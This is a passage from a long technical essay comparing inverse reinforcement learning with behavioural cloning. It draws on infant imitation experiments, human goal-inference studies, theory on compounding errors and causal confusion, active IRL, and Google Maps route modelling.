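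De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes using the connections between a person's values to infer them. He is confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never seen them near one, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. On his account, an outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value. If having flu is worth −100 to someone who thinks a vaccine cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, vaccination is worth 6 to them. An observer can infer the vaccination from the fear of flu, or the fear from the vaccination.

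De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL can mistake a means for an end, because a learner that observes someone getting vaccinated against flu may infer that they find vaccination rewarding in itself. This is a risk only if the learner's states leave out the flu, since IRL already separates what an agent wants (the reward, R) from what leads to it (the action value, Q). His stronger point is that people's behaviour reveals only a small part of what they care about, and that links between their values can be used to infer the rest.

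However, they can't distinguish an account from its negation. In De Font-Reaulx's formula, reversing the sign of every basic value also reverses every derived value, so a person who loves flu and always acts against their own wishes fits the observed behaviour just as well. The approach also assumes that the observer knows the person's beliefs and that the person reasons consistently from them. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

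### Stating the assumptions openly

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone, because their theorems apply to people as much as to machines. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as acting reasonably as well as what people do. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, and recommend finding the smallest set of normative assumptions that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

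Steinhardt and Evans discuss one possible rule, that people's choices reflect their values better when they have thought for longer, taken advice or tried out the options. This would let an observer give more weight to Bob's considered view of smoking than to his decision to smoke another cigarette. The rule is plausible, but people can also reason themselves into a bad decision.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he will win. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or the opponent's manner. They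 would still have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

Each of these remedies adds an assumption about the planner, so none of them contradicts the theorems. Researchers still dispute whether a few assumptions that most people would accept are enough to make the errors small. They could test this by paying volunteers according to a reward that isn't given to the learner, then comparing that reward with the one the learner infers. The most informative tasks would trigger biases that the model's designers hadn't anticipated. The worst-case theorems would matter little in practice if the error stayed roughly in proportion to what the model had missed, but the sceptics would be right about applications as well as logic if a small unmodelled bias often reversed the inferred goal. Such a test can cover only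 goals that an experimenter can set. Nobody can assign a volunteer a true view of how their city should look, so in Christiano's hardest cases the inferred goal could be checked only against other people's judgement.

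## Whether people copy actions or infer goals

People readily attribute goals to one another, although behaviour alone can't establish what someone wants. They may or may not use those attributions when they learn from others. A child who has watched a parent open a jar might copy the twist of the wrist or just try to get the jar open, and the two usually look the same. To tell these apart, psychologists stage demonstrations in which copying the action and pursuing the goal would lead to different behaviour.

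### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do things with five objects the children had never seen before. One was a dumbbell-shaped toy that came apart with a firm pull. Three times, the adult gripped both ends and pulled, but one hand slipped off. With another object, he tried to lower a string of beads into a cylinder and missed. He didn't look disappointed or say what he was trying to do. After each demonstration, the child had 20 seconds with the object.

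The 40 children were in four groups of ten. One group saw the adult's failed attempts, another saw the adult succeed, and the other two were controls. Children who saw only failures completed the acts as often as those who saw successes, while the control groups seldom did. If the children who saw failures had copied the adult's movements, they would have let a hand slip off the toy.

The children may still not have been thinking about the adult's intention. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, point out that a failed attempt also shows how an object works. In their first experiment, with 40 children aged about 19 months, some children saw each object only before and after the adult's actions, which a screen hid. They saw the dumbbell whole, for example, and then in two halves. In a second experiment, some children saw the relevant parts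 of each object close together, but saw no attempt to use them. Over the full 20 seconds allowed, the children in these two groups completed as many acts as those who had seen a success or a failed attempt. When the researchers counted only each child's first action, the children who had seen a success did better.

Meltzoff partly addressed the possibility that children were responding only to the toy's movements. He built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slipped off, much as the adult's hands had. Children who watched the device pulled the toy apart less often than children who watched a person. The toy's movements alone do not easily explain this difference, but the device demonstrated only one of the five objects. The experiments show that toddlers can produce a result they have never seen, which is emulation rather than copying, but they don't show whether the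 toddlers understood the adult or the toy.

### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

In an earlier study, from 1988, Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult switching on a lamp by bending forward and pressing it with her forehead. A week later, about two thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. No infant in a comparison group that hadn't seen the demonstration used their head.

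György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment in 2002 with 27 infants of the same age, but for some infants the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. Király, Csibra and Gergely report in *Beyond rational imitation* that 69 per cent of infants used their heads when the adult's hands had been free, but only 21 per cent when her hands had been occupied.

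Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants judge whether an action is reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a forehead works better than a hand. An adult with free hands would use her forehead 90 per cent of the time if it worked better and 5 per cent of the time if it didn't. Seeing her use it raises the observer's estimate from 20 per cent to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82 per cent. If her hands are full, she would use her forehead either way, so the estimate stays at 20 per cent. In IRL too, an action is evidence about someone's reasons only in comparison with what else they could have done.

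Several teams have replicated the difference, but researchers disagree about its cause. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, think that infants copy less when something distracts them. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were, they got the opposite of what the rational account predicts. Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed that copying depends on an automatic motor response and on whether the infant's posture resembles the adult's. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that Paulus's team's results have other explanations. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found that infants copied the head action from memory, but found no evidence that they reasoned about it. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match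 Two Simple Behaviors*, infants of the same age as Gergely's watched an adult with free hands hit a cup with her elbow. On the rational account, they should have inferred that she had a good reason and copied her, but they used their hands.

Király and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2002 study, now think the original explanation was close to unfalsifiable, because it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. They propose that infants treat an action as a lesson if the adult makes eye contact and talks to them. To test this, they showed the lamp to 69 infants. The adult addressed about half of them, and with the rest she acted as if nobody was watching. Infants copied her more when her hands were free than when they were occupied, but only if she addressed them. Both groups watched her for about the same length of time, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result.

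Even the infants who used their heads weren't copying the movement closely. Every infant in the experiment tried a hand first, which always worked. Of the 28 who then tried their heads, only three began with the forehead. Ten used their mouths, and others used a nose or a cheek or just leaned in close. About a third of the 28 never managed to light the lamp with their heads. They had learned something closer to an instruction, "touch it with your head", than to a movement.

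In a second experiment, with 45 infants, the adult always had free hands and addressed the infant. Far fewer infants copied her odd method if she stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark. If the lamp lit up, infants copied her a week later about as often whether or not she was in the room, which suggests they weren't doing it just to be sociable.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children copy more than they need to. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in a lower opening to get the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees and the children copied both steps. When the box was transparent, so they could see that the top hole led nowhere, the chimpanzees mostly skipped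 the useless step, while the children kept doing it.

The chimpanzees look like the better goal-learners here, and other evidence suggests that apes attend to results. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, chimpanzees could float a peanut to the top of a tube by spitting water into it. Some saw a demonstrator do this, while others saw a person pour water in from a bottle and had to think of spitting for themselves. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, chimpanzees raised by humans also use their own methods more often when the reasons for a demonstrator's movements are clear. But researchers still disagree about whether chimpanzees can imitate. *Social learning in humans and other animals* describes macaques copying something more abstract than a movement. They learned from others to touch a series of pictures in the right order, even when this required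 different movements.

Psychologists call the children's behaviour over-imitation. Király and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Ben Kenward that counts against the idea that the children wrongly believe the useless step is necessary. Preschoolers in that study copied actions they had already discovered to be unnecessary, apparently because they thought that was how one is supposed to do the task. They also objected when a third party left the unnecessary step out, as would be expected if they had learned it as a norm.

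If that interpretation is right, over-imitation is partly inference, because the children have inferred a social rule. In IRL's terms, their reward includes doing things properly as well as getting the prize out of the box. An observer who saw only a child poking the stick into the top hole couldn't distinguish this from plain copying. The children's objections to other people's behaviour provide the extra evidence.

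Over-imitation on a puzzle box wastes little effort, and elsewhere it can preserve a step that matters, such as boiling kidney beans hard. Király and colleagues make a similar point about tools and customs. Children can't work out the accepted way to use cutlery from the goal of eating, which they could achieve more easily with their hands.

### Learning from someone with different tastes

Adults can infer goals when asked to. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had people watch an animated figure move through a maze and judge where it was heading. Their model of these judgements, called inverse planning, is a form of Bayesian IRL with a few candidate goals. Peer reviewers of *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) said the model predicted people's judgements very accurately. But people who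 infer goals when a researcher asks them to might still learn by copying the rest of the time.

Collette and colleagues tested this with a task in which plain copying would sometimes fail. They scanned the brains of 50 adults and analysed the data from 43. Each participant ranked ten foods, then watched two players choose between pairs of them. The players were really computer programs, one with tastes like the participant's and one with roughly opposite tastes. All the participants learned both players' preferences correctly.

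They then watched each player use three slot machines that dispensed foods with different probabilities. The player supposedly saw which food came out, but the participant never did. On a third of the trials, the participant chose a machine instead, knowing that one of these choices would determine what they had to eat afterwards. Copying works well if the player likes the same foods as the participant, but it leads to the worst machine if the player has opposite tastes.

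Participants chose the best machine for themselves about equally often with either player. With the dissimilar player, however, they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often. Someone who just did the opposite of the player would be expected to choose the best machine less often, the worst more often, and the middle one equally often.

Collette and colleagues tested several versions of the imitation model. One could reverse what it had learned when the player had different tastes, and another also learned from the machines the player didn't choose. They also tested a model that learned the player's ranking of the machines without considering the food inside. A model that inferred each machine's foods explained the choices best, both overall and for almost every participant. Its advantage was largest for the middle machine. The imitation model placed this machine about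 halfway between the others for everyone, whereas people varied widely in how often they chose it.

The researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, although that usually means inferring the reward from behaviour. Here the participants had already learned which foods the player liked, and used this to infer what the machines did. The players valued the three foods at 3, 2 and 1, so a machine that always gave the middle food was worth as much to them as one that gave the best and the worst equally often. Participants couldn't tell two such machines apart by watching the players' choices, though the difference would matter to a participant who liked the middle food nearly as much as their favourite.

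The brain scans also fitted the inference model. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area often involved in thinking about other people's minds, tracked how much a choice was worth to the player, even when the participant would have hated the food. Participants with a stronger signal for the dissimilar player did better at choosing for themselves (correlation 0.39). The researchers found no area that tracked the imitation model's prediction errors. These results are good evidence that people can do more than copy in a task where they know the other person's tastes and would do worse if they ignored them.

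### Mixing the two strategies

*Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019) describes a task in which people could succeed either by copying actions or by inferring goals. Participants watched another player choose between slot machines that gave green, blue or red tokens. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and only the player knew which. Each machine showed its proportion of each colour, so participants could infer the valuable colour from the player's choices. They could also pick the machine the player had chosen most often. The researchers call the first approach emulation, although it involves inferring a goal and not only reproducing a result.

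On every trial, one machine was out of order, which let the researchers distinguish copying from goal inference. Suppose machines A, B and C give green tokens 75, 20 and 5 per cent of the time, and green is valuable. With A out of order, the observed player chooses B. If A then comes back and C breaks down, a participant who copies the player will choose B, while one who has inferred that green is valuable will choose A.

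Two groups of 30 people did the task, the second in a preregistered replication. Copying and goal inference both influenced choices in each group. A model of pure imitation predicted about 71 per cent of choices correctly and one of pure goal inference about 68 per cent. A model that gave more weight to whichever strategy seemed more reliable at the time reached 76.5 per cent in the first group and 74.9 per cent in the second.

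How much people copied actions rather than inferred goals depended on the conditions. The table shows differences in percentage points, and a positive number means the goal-inference model assigned a higher probability to people's actual choices than the imitation model did.

| How often the valuable colour changed | Mix of colours on each machine | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a block | One colour dominates | +5.1 | +5.0 |
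| Five times a block | One colour dominates | +5.9 | +6.1 |
| Once a block | More even | −5.3 | −4.5 |
| Five times a block | More even | +0.7 | +0.9 |

Imitation described people's choices better only when the player behaved consistently and the machines were hard to compare. When both strategies were difficult, neither had a significant advantage. People switched only partly between the two strategies. The estimated weight on goal inference averaged 60 per cent in the conditions that favoured it most and 47 per cent in those that favoured it least. The second group shifted by a similar amount.

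Most of the brain signals linked to goal inference appeared in both groups, but those linked to the reliability of imitation did not replicate. The final version of the paper was published in 2020 as *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*. The new title is more precise because participants copied which machine the player chose, not how the player moved. Inference was also much easier than it usually is in life, since there were three possible goals and the relevant facts were on the screen.

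### Learning an expert's values without reading minds

A learner can end up with an expert's values without inferring them. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) simulated learners searching a walled 10-by-10 grid for rewards. An expert was present for the first ten rounds and absent for the next ten. Some learners tended to move towards the expert, while others raised their estimate of an action's value whenever they saw the expert take it. None of them inferred the expert's goals or knowledge.

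While the expert was there, all these learners beat the best solitary learners. The ones that also built an internal map ended up with maps and action values closer to the expert's than solitary learners did, and they recovered after the researchers swapped two of the rewards. Following the expert took them to useful places, where they learned the rest from their own experience. Learners that followed the expert without building a map did worse than solitary learners once the expert had gone.

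These simulations show that this kind of learning is possible without mind-reading, but not that people do it that way. In a similar finding from people, *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020) concluded that seeing someone choose an option makes it seem more valuable, as if choosing it had earned a small reward. Ortmann, Dutt and Luhmann (2024) report in *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this effect explained people's choices better than a standard IRL process. They also describe work by Robert Hawkins and colleagues in which people seem to use a form of inference that takes little computation, treating repeated choices as a sign of high reward and varied ones as a sign of low reward.

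All these shortcuts rely on the learner and the demonstrator wanting the same things. In Keßler's grid, a reward was worth the same to both. A learner who raised the value of whatever Collette's dissimilar player chose would end up with food they disliked.

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) proposes that people infer one another's goals and then adopt them. Its main example is an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. Their performance did not improve until they had watched other children receive discs. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that the children inferred that their peers wanted discs, and so wanted them too. But the children did not see what their peers did to earn the discs, so they had little behaviour to infer a goal from. The discs may instead have become more attractive because other children had them.

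### When copying works, and what that means for memetics

Copying works best when the demonstrator acts consistently and wants what the learner wants, and when the learner can't easily see what each step does. Learners are also more likely to copy when an adult is clearly teaching. Inferring the goal works better when the demonstrator and learner have different tastes, when their options differ, as with the woman holding a blanket, or when the learner can see how the task works. People often combine copying and inference, and young children in particular may copy a method while understanding its purpose.

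The experiments count against the simplest form of memetics, in which learners copy what they see without any idea of its purpose. Toddlers didn't copy the hand that slipped, and few infants copied an action that failed to light the lamp. Adults do have some tendency to copy in this way, however. *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* describes the well-replicated finding that people start a movement faster while watching someone make a similar one.

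A broader form of memetics remains viable, and some of the results support it. Infants copied the instruction rather than the exact movement, as Dawkins predicted for children folding paper boats. Over-imitation shows that people will preserve a step even when they can't see its purpose, which is necessary for a practice to outlast anyone's understanding of it.

The experiments also bear on Sperber's objection that learners may supply most of what they seem to copy. He could be right about the dumbbell, because the toy may suggest pulling it apart. But no infant in Meltzoff's comparison group thought of the head action, so that idea must have come from the adult. Most of these experiments follow a single transmission from demonstrator to learner, whereas memetics is about what happens over many. To test memetics, researchers would need chains in which each child teaches the next a procedure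 with some useless steps and some that matter for reasons nobody in the chain can see.

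## Whether inferred goals carry over to new situations better than copied behaviour

The main advantage proponents claim for IRL over behavioural cloning is that the learner can plan a new route when the café moves. But a clone can also end up in an unfamiliar situation when nothing in the park has changed. Suppose it has learned from recordings of the walker to follow the path, and it drifts half a metre onto the lawn. The walker never drifted there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the clone's next step could take it further from the path.

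### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, but a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar states, and gets everything wrong after its first mistake. In a task of H steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then roughly

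ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, this gives 0.055 wrong steps in a 10-step task and about 5 in a 100-step task. If the clone could recover immediately from every mistake, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon introduced the standard remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner attempts the task, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples together. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Its loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, H, as long as a single bad action adds only a limited amount of loss. If mistakes are irreversible, the loss can still grow with the square of H. The expert also has to stay available,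 which is often expensive.

Later theory is more favourable to plain cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied clones trained in the usual way, by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same state and that the learner's candidate policies include the expert's. The chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, however long each run is. A departure can lose at most the whole run's reward, so the loss grows with H rather than H². This argument assumes that the clone uses the same rule at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, it has H times as much to learn, and the loss grows with H² again. The loss can also grow with H² when the expert acts randomly.

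These results also assume that the clone usually chooses exactly the expert's action, which is realistic for a chess move but not for a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions the clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if disturbances die out on their own and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In their construction, either of two systems could have produced the demonstrations, and the actions that stabilise one destabilise the other. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will therefore amplify small errors in at least one of the systems.

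The same limit applies to IRL if the learner doesn't know the transition rules and can't practise. Robot engineers had already adopted two techniques that help. One is to carry out several predicted actions before looking again, and the other is to use diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the states around the expert's usual course.

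Much of IRL's advantage over a drifting clone therefore comes from planning with known transition rules or practising in the environment, rather than from the inferred goal. Most IRL methods do at least one of these, and a plain clone does neither. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) built a robot learner that acquires both a reward and a model of how its actions change the world, which lets it plan its way back after a mistake. On a dozen tasks that robots perform by sight, it consistently beat diffusion policies cloned from the same demonstrations. Giving the clones five to ten times as many demonstrations didn't close the gap. The clones had neither a reward nor a world model, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

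### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described a different way for clones to fail. In their example, two clones learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and the first clone learns to brake only when the light is on. When it drives by itself, nothing turns the light on, and it doesn't stop for pedestrians. The clone with less information drives well.

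De Haan and colleagues pointed to the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving in a realistic video game. Some of the clones could see where the car had recently been:

| Clone | Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees recent positions | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Doesn't see them | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

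The clones with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove much worse, so an engineer choosing between them by prediction error would have picked the worse driver. De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset by asking an expert about the states where versions using different subsets disagreed, or by running those versions and comparing their rewards.

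Other researchers later found many variants. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) used only recordings to tackle policies that learn to repeat their previous action. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, also list driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each variant has needed its own fix, and Guo and colleagues call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

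Larger datasets haven't stopped robots that learn by copying from relying on irrelevant cues. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) explains that large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each with little variety and each unlike the others. Suppose one laboratory films a robot from the left as it opens drawers, and another films a robot from the right as it stacks cups. A robot trained on both datasets can tell which task to do from the camera angle, and may never learn to use the instruction it is given.

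An IRL learner has some protection against this kind of confusion. If it inferred that the driver simply likes having the brake light on, it would predict constant braking, which the recordings contradict. But it can make that prediction only if it has been given or has learned the rule that braking turns on the light, so this advantage also depends on the transition rules.

A robot that learns by imitation can still improve quickly when a person keeps correcting it. In Guo and colleagues' method, an operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and a small network learns from these corrections how to adjust the robot's actions. The network must not receive the action it is adjusting as an input, because otherwise it could cancel that action and would then have to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of corrections. With two hours of human data, a robot's success rate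 at a socket-insertion task rose from 10 to 53 per cent.

### Choosing where to watch

A learner that has seen a demonstrator under only one set of transition rules usually can't tell which of many rewards is right, although two sufficiently different sets can be enough. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2026, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list in each round and watches the demonstrator act there.

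At the drinks machine, for example, the learner should ask to see what the customer does after the engineer has swapped the wires. More records from the original wiring can't show whether the customer likes tea or likes pressing the left button.

During a warm-up, the algorithm goes through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how sensitive each environment's best policy is to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and picks the environment where this sensitivity is greatest.

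To measure transfer, the researchers plan with the inferred reward in every environment on the list and calculate how far each plan falls short of the best one under the true reward. The transfer error is the largest shortfall. They prove that after the warm-up this error falls at about 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The error in the inferred reward falls more slowly, at about 1/√n, but the shortfall depends on the square of that error. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. An environment that isn't on the list may bring a further loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because the best policy there may depend on something that can't be learned from any of the listed environments.

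The experiments compared several methods in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the largest shortfall across 1,000 new environments. The training environments all differed substantially from one another in one kind of training set and differed unevenly in another.

| Method | Environments seen in training | Shortfall (× 100), evenly diverse | Shortfall (× 100), unevenly diverse |
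|---|---|---|---|
| Active IRL, no warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active IRL, with warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRL | All, in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Imitation designed for varied conditions (RIME) | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Among the methods that saw only one environment, cloning did best. Inferring a reward was worse than copying when the learner could not tell which of the rewards that fit the behaviour was right. In the evenly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments, since RIME, which learns a single policy and no reward, did nearly as well as the IRL methods. In the unevenly diverse sets, IRL that took the environments in turn barely beat a clone that had seen only one, and the improvement came from how the environments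 were chosen. When all the environments gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well.

The claim that active IRL needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from a second experiment, with 100 small mazes. Active IRL without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as IRL that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The active version often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another.

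The proof does not cover the version that performed best in these experiments, because that version omits the warm-up the proof requires. The demonstrators were programs designed to be noisily rational, the learner knew their noise level, and the largest world had 49 states. These conditions favour IRL, which makes the good performance of single-environment cloning more striking.

### Route choice in Google Maps

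The largest published deployment of IRL, in Google Maps, relies on a modest kind of transfer, from journeys people have made to journeys between other places. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) explains why a reward suits this. The road network has about 200 million states, and a table of policies would need a separate entry for every turn and every destination. Google can also calculate the rewards once, store them, and use a fast route-finding program to answer each request.

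The researchers trained the model on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million from different dates in the same fortnight. The reported gain of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality is a relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. The baseline was the fastest route by predicted travel time, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of trips, a relative increase of 16 per cent. The average overlap between the recommended and actual routes rose less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and scooters, and doesn't cover the whole world because the researchers lacked the data. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some matches may reflect drivers following its directions.

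Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual stretches of road. In the test cities, routes from a reward made up of these adjustments exactly matched 49.3 per cent of car trips, compared with 46.3 per cent for a neural network that scored roads by features such as distance and surface. Much of the gain therefore comes from fitting particular roads, and an adjustment to one street can't improve predictions on a new one. Models trained for one region also did worse in others, which the researchers attribute to local preferences.

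Some of the adjustments don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which offset the penalty for private roads and produced better recommendations. If someone corrected the map but left the reward in place, the app might send too many people that way.

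The researchers acknowledge that the model will inevitably learn some rewards that don't reflect what people want. Their results are strong evidence that IRL can beat hand-tuned penalties on familiar roads. But they didn't test a cloned policy, so the results don't show that IRL beats copying, nor do they show that the rewards would still work after a major change to the road network.

### Generosity in a cooking game

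Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested a more ambitious kind of transfer, from one activity to another. They had 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a game in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further. Participants could help by passing onions across, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14.

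The researchers ran maximum-entropy IRL separately on each group's play. With the reward for having onions in one's own pot set at 1, the inferred reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. In six new kitchen layouts, sharing still had more weight relative to cooking in the reward learned from Latino participants than in the one learned from White participants.

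The researchers then gave the agents a task that didn't involve cooking. At each step, an agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent, while both faced unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often. An agent that only copied the cooks' movements would have been useless here, because those movements applied only to cooking.

But the researchers did much of the transfer by hand. They decided that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource", kept the learned values of 0.27 and 0.08, and added a penalty for running out of money. Given those numbers, it is unsurprising that the first agent donated more. They could have transferred a copied habit in the same way, by assuming that people who share more onions also give away more money.

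Nobody has checked either prediction, because no people played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this test for future work and give a reason the predictions might fail. Maasai men play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so a value inferred in one setting may not apply in another, even if the two look equivalent. The gap between the groups also may not be purely cultural. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants, and the researchers mention gender as another influence on how people played.

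### Where cloning does as well or better

Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour compare the two approaches in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Leaving computation aside, they conclude that IRL is preferable when a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to describe directly, and that cloning is preferable when the policy is simple and no reward the learner can represent would produce it. The walker's route across a large park might fit the first case, and a habit of always turning left the second. When each method has a suitable set of candidates with the same number of features, the two learn at the same rate. These results cover only behaviour in the environment where the expert acted, so we can't tell from them what happens when that environment changes.

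IRL also takes more computing. Training the final Google Maps model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, spread over many, even after the researchers had found ways to make training much faster. Rawat and Rust explain that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a situation. A robot arm with seven joints, each with 20 possible positions, has 1.28 billion states. Neural networks can avoid listing them all, but finding good settings for the network may also be hard. A clone doesn't have to solve the planning problem and doesn't need a behavioural model.

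The usual argument for IRL also assumes that a policy is tied to one goal. Large robot models trained by copying behaviour can take instructions in words, so a person can tell the robot that the café has moved. This weakens the case for inferring the goal when someone can state it. However, Guo and colleagues report that many of these models barely respond to changes in the wording of their instructions.

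Good performance in a new setting is weak evidence that a learner has found the true goal, because many wrong rewards would lead to the same actions there. A reward that fits the demonstrations may also work badly in a new setting. Lazzati and Metelli cite several experiments in which learners planned with an arbitrary reward of this kind and often failed to do what the expert would have wanted.

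### A test that could settle it

A fair test would give both methods the same recordings of real people, made under several different conditions, and the same access to the environment. The cloned policy should know the destination and the layout, and one version of it should be allowed to practise in the simulator the IRL learner uses for planning. The researchers would record each method's predictions, change the conditions in a way that separates the plausible goals, and then observe what the same people do. A city about to close a bridge would be a good place to try this, with drivers who don't use navigation.

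If the IRL learner's advantage comes from inferring goals, it should grow as the new conditions differ more from the old ones. If the clone that practised does equally well in those conditions, the advantage came from knowing how the environment works. Both could also fail on the same people, which would suggest that those people's goals had changed with the circumstances or that the behavioural model was wrong.

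Oliveira and colleagues could run a smaller test at little cost. They could invite their participants back to play the donation game, then check whether the inferred rewards predict each group's donations better than the number of onions the group shared.

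## How learning the wrong goal from demonstrations does harm

A wrongly learned reward does harm when a machine acts on it in a situation where a different action would better serve the person's real goal. In other situations a wrong reward can be useful, like the one Google Maps learned for a road in Nottingham. The amount of harm depends on how the error arose and how strongly the machine optimises the reward.

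### How demonstrations lead to a wrong reward

A learner can't infer a goal that it has no way to represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose owner pushes its arm down to make it carry cups close to the table. None of the robot's candidate rewards includes distance from the table, so an ordinary learner will attribute the push to some other feature that the push happened to change. Considering several candidate rewards doesn't prevent this mistake if all of them are wrong.

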